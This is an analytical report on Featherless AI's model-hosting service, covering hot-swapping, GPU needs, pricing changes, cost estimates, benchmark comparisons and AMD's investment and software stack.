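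An average of 250 milliseconds is possible if it includes requests that didn't need to wait. If the model is already loaded for 19 requests in 20 and the twentieth waits 5 seconds, the average wait is 250 milliseconds. But Featherless described its figure as the average for cold starts, which happen only when the model isn't loaded. The figure might also be right for very small models, but not for the large ones advertised in the same post. Cheah's range of 5 to 30 seconds is the most believable of the four claims because it is the most recent and the least flattering, and ordinary hardware can achieve it.

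Starting a model from scratch usually takes less than the 30 minutes used in the comparison. Stoyanov and colleagues started Llama 3.1 8B from scratch on an H100 in 4 to 124 seconds, using four different programs. Half an hour is plausible for a big model on a newly rented machine, since downloading 140 GB at one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes before loading begins. A rival that already had the weights nearby would need much less time.

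### Published systems that swap models

In his 2024 post, Cheah said that Hugging Face, Together AI and others had failed to build such a system. Featherless's technology is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how well it works. Other teams have since published similar systems, and their results support the claim that swapping models can take a few seconds.

Stoyanov and colleagues built SwapServeLLM, which runs each model's slow startup once, in advance. It then saves a snapshot of the GPU's memory in the server's main memory and pauses the model. When a request arrives, it copies the snapshot back and the model resumes. If the GPU is full, the system first removes the model with the fewest waiting requests or, in a tie, the one unused for longest.

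With vLLM, restoring a model of 1 to 14 billion parameters took 5.5 to 7.5 seconds, 18 to 31 times faster than starting it from scratch. Even the smallest model took 5.5 seconds, because vLLM had reserved more than 70 GB of the GPU's memory for it and the system had to restore all of that. With Ollama, a simpler program that reserves only what it needs, restoring took 0.75 to 4.6 seconds. Ollama starts quickly anyway, so the gain was much smaller. Restoring the 14-billion-parameter model took 4.6 seconds, compared with 5.9 seconds to start it from scratch.

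Nvidia sells a similar feature in its Run:ai software, which moves idle models to main memory but leaves their programs running. Nvidia's *Cut Model Deployment Costs While Keeping Performance With GPU Memory Swap* reports tests of three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on a mid-range GPU. A swapped-out model produced its first token 2.4 to 3.1 seconds after a request, compared with 146 to 208 seconds when the server started it from scratch. A model already in GPU memory took at most a quarter of a second. Nvidia was advertising its own product, but its numbers are close to those of Stoyanov and colleagues, who tested a different system.

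Neither design would work unchanged for Featherless, because both keep every idle model in main memory. If the average model takes up 8 GB, 40,000 models would need 320,000 GB, and the server on which Stoyanov and colleagues tested vLLM had 221 GB. Featherless must keep most of its catalogue in network storage, which is slower. It may keep recently used models in main memory, which would help explain why its claimed times vary so much.

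### How many GPUs does a large catalogue need?

Hot-swapping saves money only if few models are in use at the same moment. Xiang and colleagues give a formula for the average number in use:

E[m] = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

- E[m] is the average number of models with at least one request in progress.
- M is the number of models in the catalogue.
- λ is the number of requests per second for each model.
- T is the average number of seconds a request takes.

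The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that every model is equally popular. At Alibaba, the rarely used models each received about one request every 27 seconds, and a request took 16.79 seconds. Out of 100 such models, about 46 would be busy at any time. If each busy model needs its own GPU until it finishes answering, the 100 models need about 46 GPUs, so swapping lets each GPU serve only about two models.

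The result is very different for models that people seldom use. If each model in a catalogue of 30,000 received one 20-second request an hour, about 167 models would be busy at once, on average. With one request a day, about 7 would be. These request rates are invented, but they show how a company could offer tens of thousands of models with a few hundred GPUs. The cost depends on how many people are using the service and how widely their requests are spread across models, and an unused model costs only its storage.

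Featherless's GPU count is probably closer to a few hundred than to the "few thousand GPUs" that Cheah mentioned to Latka, apparently as an illustration. Even at $2 an hour each, renting 2,000 GPUs would cost about $2.9 million a month, more than five times the company's revenue at the time.

Xiang and colleagues built a system called Aegaeon for the harder case in which many models are in use at once. Aegaeon can swap models in the middle of an answer, whereas earlier systems waited for the request to finish. This works because a GPU generates text faster than users need it. In one of their examples, a GPU has users waiting on three different models. It takes 25 milliseconds to produce a token, but each user is promised one only every 100 milliseconds. The GPU works on each model for 3 seconds, generating 120 tokens, and spends 3 seconds in total on swapping, so a full round takes 12 seconds.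 At the promised rate, 120 tokens also take 12 seconds to deliver, so users see no interruption.

This works only if swapping models is very fast. Starting a 13-billion-parameter model in vLLM took up to 26.9 seconds. Aegaeon cuts the swap to less than a second by keeping the program running between models, managing the GPU's memory itself and often copying the next model in before the current one has finished.

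In tests, 10 GPUs generated answers for 70 models, which Xiang and colleagues describe as seven models per GPU. Another six GPUs processed the users' prompts, so the ratio for the whole system was closer to four. In Alibaba's commercial service, Aegaeon cut the number of GPUs needed to serve 47 models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. These models must have received more requests than most in Featherless's catalogue do, and 19 of them were so large that each copy needed four GPUs.

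Aegaeon's advantage depended on users being willing to wait. The normal target in the tests was a first token within 10 seconds. When Xiang and colleagues cut the target to 2 seconds and also required faster text generation, Aegaeon no longer beat a system that kept two models in each GPU's memory. Swapping suits customers who want a rare model and will accept a delay, but a company that needs instant replies all day is better off with a GPU that always holds its model.

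### Sharing one base model with LoRA

A service can offer many fine-tunes more efficiently if they share a base model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Where the original model multiplies by a large matrix W, the adapted one multiplies by W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 262,144, or 0.4% as many.

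One GPU can therefore hold a single copy of the base model and hundreds of adapters. It can also batch requests for different adapters, because they all need the same multiplication by W and differ only in the small extra step.

Featherless requires full weights rather than adapters, so anyone who has trained a LoRA adapter must first add BA to W and upload the complete model. This gives up LoRA's savings, but it lets Featherless treat all fine-tunes the same way, including those whose makers changed every weight or blended several models. That flexibility is useful for a catalogue of whatever people upload to Hugging Face. LoRA would be cheaper for a business with hundreds of adapters for one base model.

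### How many models are really available?

The catalogue has grown quickly. The 2026 figures below come from Featherless and from Rodriguez and colleagues, and the earlier ones come from the company's posts.

| Date | Models |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | More than 450 |
| March 2025 | More than 4,000 |
| June 2025 | More than 6,700 |
| April 2026 | More than 30,000 |
| August 2026 | More than 40,000 |

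Some of the company's pages are out of date. The compatibility page still lists 4,000 models, and Featherless' *The Future of AI is Open* gives both 20,000 and 30,500. The total grows partly automatically as other people publish models, because Featherless adds public ones that have at least 100 downloads.

In June 2025, the company said it aimed to host all public models on Hugging Face by the end of 2026. It will almost certainly miss that target, since its 40,000 models are a little over 1% of the models there. Cheah gave Latka a smaller goal of 100,000.

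A model counts as available if Featherless will load it when a customer requests it. Cheah told Latka that the models are not all live at once. The number in GPU memory at any time must be far smaller than the number available, but Featherless has not disclosed it.

AMD's *Powering Open-Model Inference at Scale with TensorWave and Featherless AI* (2026), the abstract of a July conference session, describes Featherless as using TensorWave's AMD-based cloud to serve "hundreds of models", a much lower number. This doesn't contradict the larger totals, because it covers only one supplier. The figure could be the number of models that customers actually use there, or the number that Featherless has prepared for AMD's chips. Either way, a customer who needs a particular model on AMD hardware can't assume that all 40,000 will work.

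### What do users give up?

The most obvious drawback is the cold start, the wait while a model loads into memory. Featherless advertises "no cold-start management", which means that customers don't have to manage cold starts themselves, though they still experience them. The delay mostly affects people who use rare models, because popular models are usually in memory already. These users also have the most reason to choose Featherless. If they pause for long enough, another model may replace theirs in memory, and they will have to wait again.

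Long texts are also a problem for many of the models. Featherless lists Llama 3.3 70B with a limit of 32,768 tokens for the prompt and answer together. Several other providers already offered 131,000 tokens for that model in March 2025, according to *open inference pricing*, a dataset that compares providers. A shorter limit reduces the memory each conversation can take up, which leaves room for more users on the same GPU. Some newer and larger models on Featherless have limits of up to 262,144 tokens. An evidently outdated passage further down the same compatibility page gives a limit of 16,000 tokens or less for every model.

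The company's stated speed target is only more than 10 tokens a second. Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, which is faster than most people read, so it is fine for conversation. It is slow for software that needs the complete output before its next step. At that rate, a 3,000-token program takes five minutes to generate.

The dataset records delay and speed, apparently in seconds and tokens per second. The measurements date from March 2025, before the Series A paid for more servers, so Featherless may well be faster now.

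| Model | Featherless | Another provider |
|---|---|---|
| Magnum v4 72B | 2.8 seconds, then 11.7 tokens/s | Infermatic: 0.8 seconds, then 22.5 tokens/s |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2.1 seconds, then 13.1 tokens/s | DeepInfra: 0.3 seconds, then 50.8 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.1 seconds, then 19.5 tokens/s | Together: 0.9 seconds, then 58.9 tokens/s |

Featherless was not always the slowest. On DeepSeek-R1 it was faster than DeepInfra, which generated 10 tokens a second, and on Magnum it was only slightly slower than Mancer, another provider. But its 52-second delay on DeepSeek-R1 was more than twice any other provider's. The cause might have been a cold start, since the model is one of the largest in the catalogue, or a queue for the few servers that could run it.

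Featherless also ran models of very different sizes at nearly the same speed. Rocinante, with 12 billion parameters, ran at 11.5 tokens a second, and Magnum, with 72 billion, ran at 11.7. The smaller model should be much faster, because a GPU has to read only a sixth as much data per token. Customers seem to have gotten speeds close to Featherless's target of 10 tokens a second, probably because it put enough users on each GPU to keep the speed just above the target, or deliberately held it there.

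Pingoru, a site that monitors online services, tracks Featherless's reliability by reading the company's own status page every five minutes. It does not send test requests, so its figures are not an independent check. Pingoru's *Featherless AI Outage History* counts 119 outages between 27 April and 17 June 2026, totalling 26 hours. Pingoru's *Is Featherless AI down?* lists 1,832 incidents in 90 days and an uptime of 99.33%, so the two pages must define an incident differently. If the uptime figure is right, it means nearly five hours of downtime a month.

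Most of these outages affected only one class of model. On 17 June, six classes, including the company's own QRWKV-72B, had an error rate of 100% for about an hour each. Other classes that day had error rates of 11.1%, 14.3% and 20%, which match one failure in nine, seven and five requests. With so few requests in an hour, a rate of 100% could mean a single failed request. Busier models failed less often. In the hours when the status page reported problems with them, DeepSeek V3 failed on 4.4% of requests, GLM 5.2 on 2.7% and Llama 3.1 8B on 1.3%. Featherless has to load rarely used models from storage most often, so failed loading could explain the difference, although the status page does not give causes.

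## How does Featherless charge, and do the prices cover its costs?

When Featherless launched in June 2024, it charged a flat fee of $10 or $25 a month for the use of any model. The fee covered unlimited tokens but only a few requests at a time. Cheah wrote on Product Hunt that the flat fee was meant to keep customers from worrying about "token pricing in their day-to-day usage". By September 2026, the company charged most new customers by the token instead.

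### What a concurrent unit buys

A flat plan comes with a fixed number of concurrent units, which requests occupy while they run. Featherless' *Concurrent Unit Limits* (2026) sets the number for each request by the size of the model:

- A model with fewer than 16 billion parameters takes one unit.
- A model with fewer than 35 billion takes two.
- A model with 70 billion or more takes four.

With four units, a customer can run four small requests at once, two larger ones, one very large one, or a mix, such as one larger and two small. If a fifth small request arrives while four are running, Featherless rejects it with an error code. A few models, such as QRWKV-72B, are exceptions to the size rule.

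The units limit how fast a customer can use the service, but not how much they can use in a month. Cheah told Latka that the $25 buys a fraction of a GPU's computing power, and the cap keeps that fraction small.

The top category is very broad, though. It includes Llama 3.3 70B and Moonshot's Kimi models, the latest of which, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In September 2026, Featherless charged pay-per-token customers $0.75 per million output tokens for Llama and $15 for Kimi K3, while flat-rate subscribers could use either. This breadth mattered less in 2024, when Cheah's launch post gave a 72-billion-parameter model as an example of a large one.

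### From flat fees to charges per token

In early April 2026, Featherless sold only flat plans to customers of its shared service. By 15 September, Featherless' *Plans* listed one flat plan and two that charge by the token.

| Date | Plan | Price | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Basic | $10 a month | Models up to 15 billion parameters, 2 units, 16K tokens of context |
| April 2026 | Premium | $25 a month | Any model, 4 units, 32K tokens |
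| April 2026 | Scale | $75 a month and up | As many units as the customer buys |
| April 2026 | Max | $200 a month | Any model, 8 units, 256K tokens |
| September 2026 | Chat | $25 a month | Any model, 4 units, 32K tokens |
| September 2026 | Developer | From $50 a month in credits | Charges per token, 100 units, 256K tokens |
| September 2026 | Pay-As-You-Go | No monthly minimum | Charges per token, 100 units, 256K tokens |

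On the two newer plans, customers buy credits in advance and Featherless deducts the cost of each successful request. According to Featherless' *Developer and Credits*, that cost is input tokens times the input price, plus output tokens times the output price. For GLM-5.3, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the prices are $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. If a prompt begins with a long passage that Featherless has processed recently, Featherless can reuse that work and charges only $0.26 per million tokens for the repeated part. Some rarely used models cost more than others of the same type, presumably because Featherless has to load them for only a few requests.

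The change came between early April and 24 August 2026, most likely in late July or August. In March the company was still promoting fixed prices for AI agents as a cure for "token anxiety", according to Plushcap's *March 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blog posts. The service description that Featherless provides for AI tools still listed only flat plans in a copy from 28 July, though it may have been out of date. A company post of 24 August describes the Developer plan and its token prices, according to Plushcap's *August 2026 Summaries* (2026).

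Featherless does not seem to have explained the change in public. None of its five blog posts that August was about it, although one discussed how agents were driving up token use and recommended dedicated GPUs for the heaviest users. Two smaller hosts gave their reasons. Umans cancelled its flat plan from 1 August because many customers "run fleets of agents 24/7", according to an email reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Umans Cancels Founding Plans* (2026). In crof's *Pricing Changes*, the owner of the other host apologised for a "substantial misjudgement" of costs and ended all subscriptions. Featherless probably had the same problem, since it was already warning in April that speeds on its $200 plan might fall after continuous use.

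The $25 plan kept its price and limits but now has stricter rules. Featherless' *Terms of Service* (2024) allowed individual subscribers to use their plans interactively or for prototypes and experiments. The Chat plan excludes app traffic, background automation and benchmarking. The old Scale plan allowed any use, even resale, and its closest flat-rate replacement is a dedicated GPU contract. In November 2026 Featherless still advertised "Flat-rate pricing designed for scale with unlimited tokens" on its homepage. This is misleading, because the only plan with unlimited tokens excludes app traffic.

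### Why unlimited use is hard to sustain

If a subscriber on the $25 plan keeps one GLM-5.3 request running at all times, at 10 tokens a second, the model writes about 25.9 million tokens in 30 days. At $4.40 per million, those tokens are worth about $114, more than four times the fee. *A Primer on Model Hosts*, an anonymous user guide on Rentry, put Featherless's speed at 10 to 40 tokens a second, so 10 is a cautious assumption.

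If the subscriber sends 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 tokens of output, the month also includes 207 million input tokens, worth $290 at the full price or $54 if Featherless can reuse its earlier work on all of them. Agents tend to use a lot of input because they resend their instructions, files and earlier steps each time they act.

Most people who chat with a model use far less. Someone who sends 50 messages a day, each with 4,000 tokens of earlier conversation and a 400-token reply, would use about $11 worth of GLM-5.3 a month. Many models are also much cheaper. Running four simultaneous requests to Llama 3.1 8B all month would produce 104 million output tokens, worth about $8 at the price in LLMReference's *Featherless*.

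The cap limits the loss on any one subscriber, but at full token prices it would still take about 27 of these light users to make up for the nonstop user. A flat fee can therefore work if nearly all subscribers are people typing messages, which the ban on automation is meant to ensure.

### How do the token prices compare with rivals'?

Featherless has published comparisons with several competitors. The table below combines two of them: *The Together AI alternative for open-model inference*, from August 2026, and *The Fireworks AI alternative that doesn't retire your model*, which uses prices from 16 September. Each entry gives the input price, then the output price, in dollars per million tokens.

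| Model | Featherless, August | Together AI, August | Featherless, September | Fireworks, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.00 / 10.00 | 3.00 / 15.00 | 3.00 / 15.00 | 3.00 / 15.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.00 / 4.00 | 1.40 / 4.40 | 1.40 / 4.40 | 1.40 / 4.40 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.77 / 3.50 | 1.20 / 4.50 | 0.80 / 3.40 | 0.95 / 4.00 |
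| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.60 / 3.20 | 1.74 / 3.48 | 1.60 / 3.20 | 1.32 / 3.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.22 / 0.66 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.55 / 2.20 | 0.30 / 1.20 | 0.55 / 2.20 | 0.30 / 1.20 |

In August, Featherless was a third cheaper than Together AI on Kimi K3 and 83% more expensive on MiniMax M3. The Together AI prices used here match the other sources that list them. Together AI's *Kimi K3* gives the same $3 and $15, and Morph's *Together AI Pricing* gives the same prices for MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2.

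Featherless's price advantage on Kimi K3 lasted only weeks. By mid-September it had raised its prices for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120B to exactly what Together had charged in August, and LLMReference still found the higher Kimi K3 price in November. Featherless had said in August that its lower prices came from cheaper AMD hardware and that this advantage "doesn't expire". It may have found the August prices too low to cover its costs, or decided that customers would pay the usual rate.

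Some independent evidence also counts against the hardware explanation. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* compares AMD's MI325X, which Featherless uses, with Nvidia's H200 on earlier Kimi models. At 24 tokens a second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.67 on the AMD chip and $0.32 on the Nvidia one. The AMD chip was 10% cheaper per hour but processed less than half as many tokens. Featherless says it has written its own software to improve the performance of AMD's chips, which could narrow the gap.

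The company's percentage comparisons are based on equal amounts of input and output, but most real workloads have much more input. Featherless describes its DeepSeek V4 Pro price as 9% lower than Fireworks's, but it is 11% higher when there are nine input tokens for every output token.

Featherless is most competitive on models that rivals don't sell by the token. Fireworks, for example, runs customers' own fine-tunes only on dedicated GPUs, from $8 an hour, while Featherless charges by the token for public fine-tunes. But Featherless's most dramatic example unfairly compares $420 a month for Kimi K2.6 on its own service with $43,800 for dedicated GPUs at Fireworks, which was about to stop selling that model by the token. A customer could have bought the same number of tokens from Together for about $570 at Together's August price.

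The comparison with closed models has also become less favourable. Featherless claims to have cut inference costs "by over 10 times across all AI models". Its price guide from late 2026 lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 for input and $20 for output, which is about three times Featherless's input price for GLM-5.3 and four and a half times its output price. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $2 and $10, costs less than Kimi K3 on Featherless. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, also a closed model, is the cheapest in all four of the guide's sample tasks.

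### The $7,500 dedicated node

Customers with heavy, steady use can rent GPUs that they don't share with other customers. In July 2026 Featherless began offering GLM 5.2 this way for a flat $7,500 a month (Lagonsin, 2026, *Featherless launches fixed-fee GLM 5.2 private cloud*). Featherless' *From expensive closed-source AI factories to efficient open-source factories* gives the exact price as $7,592 for four MI325X GPUs, or $2.60 per GPU-hour. The fee includes engineers who set up and tune the system.

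The company describes this product inconsistently. In its comparison with Together, it calls the machine a "full managed node" and says it costs about 4.3 times less than a full Together node, which has eight H100s. But the GLM 5.2 machine has four GPUs, and the company's price guide calls it a "half node". Four of Together's H100s cost $16,031 a month, about twice as much as Featherless's machine. The AMD machine does have an advantage for very large models, because it has more memory. GLM 5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so its FP8 weights take up 753 GB. Four MI325X GPUs hold 1,024 GB, while eight H100s hold 640 GB.

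Cheah told Stan that a similar closed model would cost $50,000 or more a month at this scale. In the company's own example, eight coding agents running day and night would cost about $150,000 with Claude Opus, assuming 1 billion output tokens, 15 billion new input tokens and 100 billion repeated ones. At Featherless's September token prices for GLM 5.2, the same work would cost about $40,000. More than three-quarters of the advertised saving therefore comes from switching to a cheaper model and the rest from renting the node, so a customer who needs Opus for its quality would get neither part of the saving.

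Featherless also reports that a major telecommunications company cut its monthly bill from about $150,000 to $7,600. It doesn't name the company, and the figures match those in its hypothetical example, so this is weak evidence of what other customers would save.

For many customers, paying by the token is cheaper than paying for a dedicated node. A GLM 5.3 node becomes cheaper than Featherless's own token price for that model only above about 147 million tokens a day, assuming 90% input and no discount for repeated text. The price guide's break-even point of about 45 million tokens a day compares the node with paying for Opus 5.5 instead. Featherless acknowledges in *Dedicated GPU inference* that light or occasional users should pay by the token.

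### Do the prices cover the cost of serving?

Featherless doesn't publish its costs, but the node's price allows a rough estimate, assuming $7,592 at least covers what Featherless pays for the four GPUs. The company measured the GPUs' speed on GLM 5.2 with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The four GPUs produced a total of 1,034 output tokens a second while handling 16 requests at once.

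At that rate, the node would process 21.7 billion input tokens and generate 2.7 billion output tokens a month. Customers paying by the token would owe about $42,000 at September prices, or about $15,000 if all the input qualified for the discount on repeated text. Token revenue would therefore cover the node's price if the GPUs ran at between a fifth and a half of capacity, depending on how much of the input was discounted.

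The same GPUs produce 112 tokens a second when handling one request at a time. Running at that rate all month would bring in about $4,600 at full prices, well short of $7,592. Popular models attract enough simultaneous requests to avoid this shortfall, but most of Featherless's catalogue consists of rarely used models, which often don't.

The same test applies to the flat plan. At full load, the node costs $2.79 per million output tokens, including the accompanying input. The nonstop subscriber would then cost Featherless about $72 a month, which is less than the $114 list price of the output but nearly three times the fee. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on MI355X* puts the cost of an earlier GLM model on a newer AMD chip at $0.43 to $0.60 per million tokens, counting both input and output. At that rate, this subscriber would cost between $100 and $140 a month. On these estimates, a $25 subscriber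 becomes unprofitable after about four to eight hours of continuous output a day, which few people chatting with a model would approach.

Other figures from the company look much worse. It says one MI325X sustains 500 million tokens a month on gpt-oss-120B. If that includes input, the tokens are worth at most $300, compared with $1,898 for a quarter of the node's price. The token figure is hard to reconcile with the GLM measurements, because gpt-oss-120B is less than a sixth the size of GLM 5.2 and should run much faster. It may describe a typical customer's use instead of the hardware's limit.

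### Customers, revenue and margins

The monthly revenue range of $250,000 to $500,000 comes from a rough calculation in Cheah's interview with Latka. Cheah said Featherless had more than 10,000 customers and that the typical entry-level customer paid $25 a month. Latka multiplied these figures and asked whether monthly revenue was about $250,000. Cheah said it was higher, because customers who needed 100 or 1,000 simultaneous requests brought in about half the revenue.

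Cheah's figures are slightly inconsistent. If 10,000 individuals each paid $25 and larger customers brought in the same amount in total, revenue would already have been $500,000 a month. Probably some individuals were on the $10 plan, or the 10,000 included people who had stopped paying.

According to Latka's written summary of the interview, the largest customer pays $1 million to $2 million a year. That would be between a sixth and two-thirds of the company's revenue, a serious loss if the customer left. Cheah himself was more tentative, saying that renting two of the largest servers would cost a customer about a million dollars a year and that the company was negotiating contracts worth several million.

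Featherless's profit margins are unknown. Latka's summary calls the flat-rate plans "margin-positive", but also notes that the interview did not cover gross margin or profitability. The closest thing to a cost figure is Cheah's "yes" when Latka suggested that Featherless might be spending more than $100,000 a month on data centres. If it spent only slightly more than that, GPU rental took between 20% and 40% of revenue, but that share could have been far higher. At an assumed average salary of $10,000 a month, the 27 employees would cost another $270,000 a month. Salaries and $100,000 of rent would together exceed revenue unless revenue was in the upper half of Cheah's range.

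## Why did AMD invest, and is Featherless still neutral?

AMD sells the main alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, but many customers stay with Nvidia because their software works best on its chips. Featherless runs open-weight models on AMD's chips and sells access to people who don't need to know which chip they are using. That gives AMD a good reason to own part of the company. AMD's stake also casts doubt on Featherless's claim, in its funding announcement, to be "the neutral layer for open models", unaligned with any chipmaker.

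### Why CUDA keeps customers on Nvidia

To run a language model, a GPU performs many kinds of mathematical operation, and it needs a small program, called a kernel, for each one. A kernel divides the work among thousands of processing units and controls when data moves in and out of memory. Two kernels that compute the same thing on the same chip can differ severalfold in speed. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing and running kernels, and it includes large libraries of ready-made kernels that Nvidia has been tuning since 2007. It officially supports only Nvidia's GPUs.

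ROCm is AMD's open-source counterpart to CUDA. Its programming language is so close to CUDA's that tools can convert much of the code automatically. But a converted kernel may be correct but slow, because AMD's chips differ internally from Nvidia's, and then someone has to tune it again by hand.

Developers usually tune new models for Nvidia GPUs first because most of their users have them, so AMD's users have to wait. Ye (2026), whose company, Wafer, runs models on AMD's chips, writes in *Performance per dollar is getting faster and cheaper* that people are lucky to find a ready-made software package that runs a brand-new model on AMD at all. He says that making the model fast can take weeks of engineering, and by then a newer one is out.

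Moonshot's Kimi K3 had this kind of trouble in 2026. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the standard version of vLLM could run the model on AMD's MI355X on release day, but only for short, self-contained requests. AMD's kernels failed on long, multi-step sessions, and vLLM was unusable for such work on that chip during the first week.

Some of the gaps are small and technical. Until version 7.14, ROCm had no function for copying many blocks of data between a server's main memory and its GPUs in one batch, so vLLM had to copy them one by one. This made it slow to keep the caches of long conversations in main memory. Nvidia's best setups for the model MiniMax M3 used this technique whenever they handled more than 20 sessions at once, but none of AMD's best setups used it.

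Delays like these can cancel out AMD's lower prices. Featherless charges $7,592 a month for four of AMD's MI325X GPUs, and according to Featherless AI's *Dedicated GPU inference on capacity reserved for you alone*, Nvidia's B300 costs more than three times as much per hour. Choosing AMD would save a customer at least $15,000 a month. But if the customer needs two engineers for a month, at $15,000 each, to get a new model running well, that uses up two months of savings, and the next model may need the same work again. A company that hosts models for thousands of customers can do the work once for all of them.

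Customers who use a model through an API avoid the problem. Their programs send and receive text in the same format whether the model runs on CUDA or ROCm. Featherless said in its announcement that its partnership with AMD ensures the most significant open models run natively on ROCm. Each model that does so removes a reason to insist on Nvidia, and AMD gains users who don't need to know about ROCm.

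AMD gains less if Featherless doesn't share its improvements. The announcement promised a stack that can be open "from model to metal", but Featherless AI's *Take back control of your coding-AI bill* gives "proprietary optimization" of GLM 5.2 as a reason for using AMD's chips. Other AMD customers can't use proprietary code. AMD still gets more demand for its chips and a public example of them working, but ROCm improves only if Featherless contributes code or reports the faults it finds.

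AI may also reduce AMD's software problem without Featherless's help. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that Anthropic's model got prompt processing for one AI model working on the MI355X in about three days and wrote almost all of the kernels. Anthropic said this kind of work had previously taken up to 12 months. According to AMD's *News Highlights*, AMD and Anthropic have since begun a multiyear project to use Claude to speed up ROCm's development. This is good for AMD but less clearly so for Featherless, which attributes its low prices on AMD's chips to a year of work on kernels and related software. If a model can write those kernels in days, competitors can catch up quickly.

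### How well do open models run on AMD's chips in 2026?

The results depend heavily on the model and the software. AMD did well in the 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies submit their own results under common rules. According to StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 gains*, the MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 in total throughput on Llama 2 70B and reached 92% to 104% of the speed of the newer B300, depending on how quickly the test required answers. Nvidia was still well ahead in very large systems. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia's setup, the largest anyone had entered in the benchmark, reached about 2.49 million tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1.

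Llama 2 came out in 2023, so AMD had plenty of time to tune its software for it. AgentX, a benchmark that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis released in August 2026, is a much harder test for AMD. It replays recordings of real programming sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The requests are very long. In the tests of DeepSeek V4, the median was 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. Quilici and colleagues compared the MI355X with several Nvidia systems, including the GB300, which links 72 GPUs in one rack.

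| Model | How the MI355X compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Equal to a B200 running vLLM in performance per dollar until 21 August, then behind |
| Kimi K3 | Better value than the GB300 rack for responses that took 40 to 60 seconds, but only with AMD's own software |
| GLM 5.3 | Up to 5 times as expensive per token at 150 tokens a second per user, though AMD's own software did better than the GB300 rack at some speeds |
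| Qwen3.5 397B | More than 20 times worse at 90 tokens a second per user |
| MiniMax M3 | Far behind, especially on long texts |

The DeepSeek result changed within a week because Nvidia and Inferact improved vLLM, with no change to either chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* still calls it a close race. AMD's better results on Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 came from ATOM, AMD's own program for running models. Quilici and colleagues say that most AI labs don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks too many features, so customers who rely on vLLM or SGLang, a similar program, will often see worse performance.

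GLM 5.3 matters most for Featherless, which recommends the MI325X for it. Quilici and colleagues found that at 150 tokens a second per user, Nvidia would be cheaper per token even if AMD gave its chips away, because the owner would still have to pay for power and hosting. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* attributes this to AMD's software, not the cost of the hardware. However, Featherless's AMD machine doesn't operate at that speed. On the previous version, GLM 5.2, it generates 112 tokens a second in FP8 for a single user, and fewer for each user when several share it.

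Featherless's own comparison for GLM 5.3 is far more favorable to AMD. The company says four B300s deliver only about 11.5% more throughput than four MI325Xs. At more than three times the price per hour, the Nvidia machine would cost at least 2.7 times as much per token. However, Featherless markets the AMD machine for coding agents but measured its published speeds with 8,000-token prompts, and Quilici and colleagues consider such fixed-length tests a poor guide to how agents work. Featherless also estimates about 73 tokens a second per session with five sessions at once, citing unpublished internal tests with longer texts.

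Two other comparisons favour AMD, and both involve companies with an interest in its success. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) found the MI355X about 30% faster than the B200 on gpt-oss-120B and 27% faster on Qwen3-Next-80B. On Kimi K2.6 it was 14% slower, but it pulled ahead when many people used the model at once. TensorWave, which rents out only AMD GPUs, hosted the AMD side of the tests. Ye reports that Wafer got 80% of a B200's throughput from the MI355X on GLM 5.2, at less than half the cost. Wafer got this result after specially tuning the model, which AMD would like its customers not to have to do.

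### AMD Ventures and TensorWave

AMD Ventures has more than 70 active portfolio companies and has invested over $2 billion in AI, according to AMD's *Advancing AI by Investing in the Innovators Shaping the Future*. Even if AMD had supplied all $20 million of Featherless's Series A, that would be less than 1% of its AI investment.

Sagi Paz, who runs AMD Ventures, explained its role in an interview at an AMD event in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Physical AI emerges as AMD Ventures' next major focus* (2026), AMD's strategy combines its own research, acquisitions, and investment in companies that make its products more useful. AMD paid for SiliconANGLE's coverage of the event, though the outlet says sponsors have no editorial control. AMD's acquisitions can be far larger than its venture investments. Euronews' *Nvidia rival AMD bets $8.2bn on the 'godmother of AI'* (2026) covers its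 purchase of AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, for about 400 times what Featherless raised.

Paz said AMD Ventures invests between $1 million and tens of millions of dollars at a time. He wants each company to be a good investment in its own right, but is most interested when AMD can offer it something other investors can't. Featherless fits well because it needs GPUs and benefits from help with ROCm.

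AMD Ventures takes an observer seat instead of a board seat in about half of the companies it invests in. An observer attends board meetings but has no vote and no legal duty to put the startup's interests first, which avoids a conflict when those interests differ from AMD's. Neither company has announced which kind of seat, if any, AMD has at Featherless. Even an observer could learn what Nvidia charges Featherless and which models run badly on AMD's chips.

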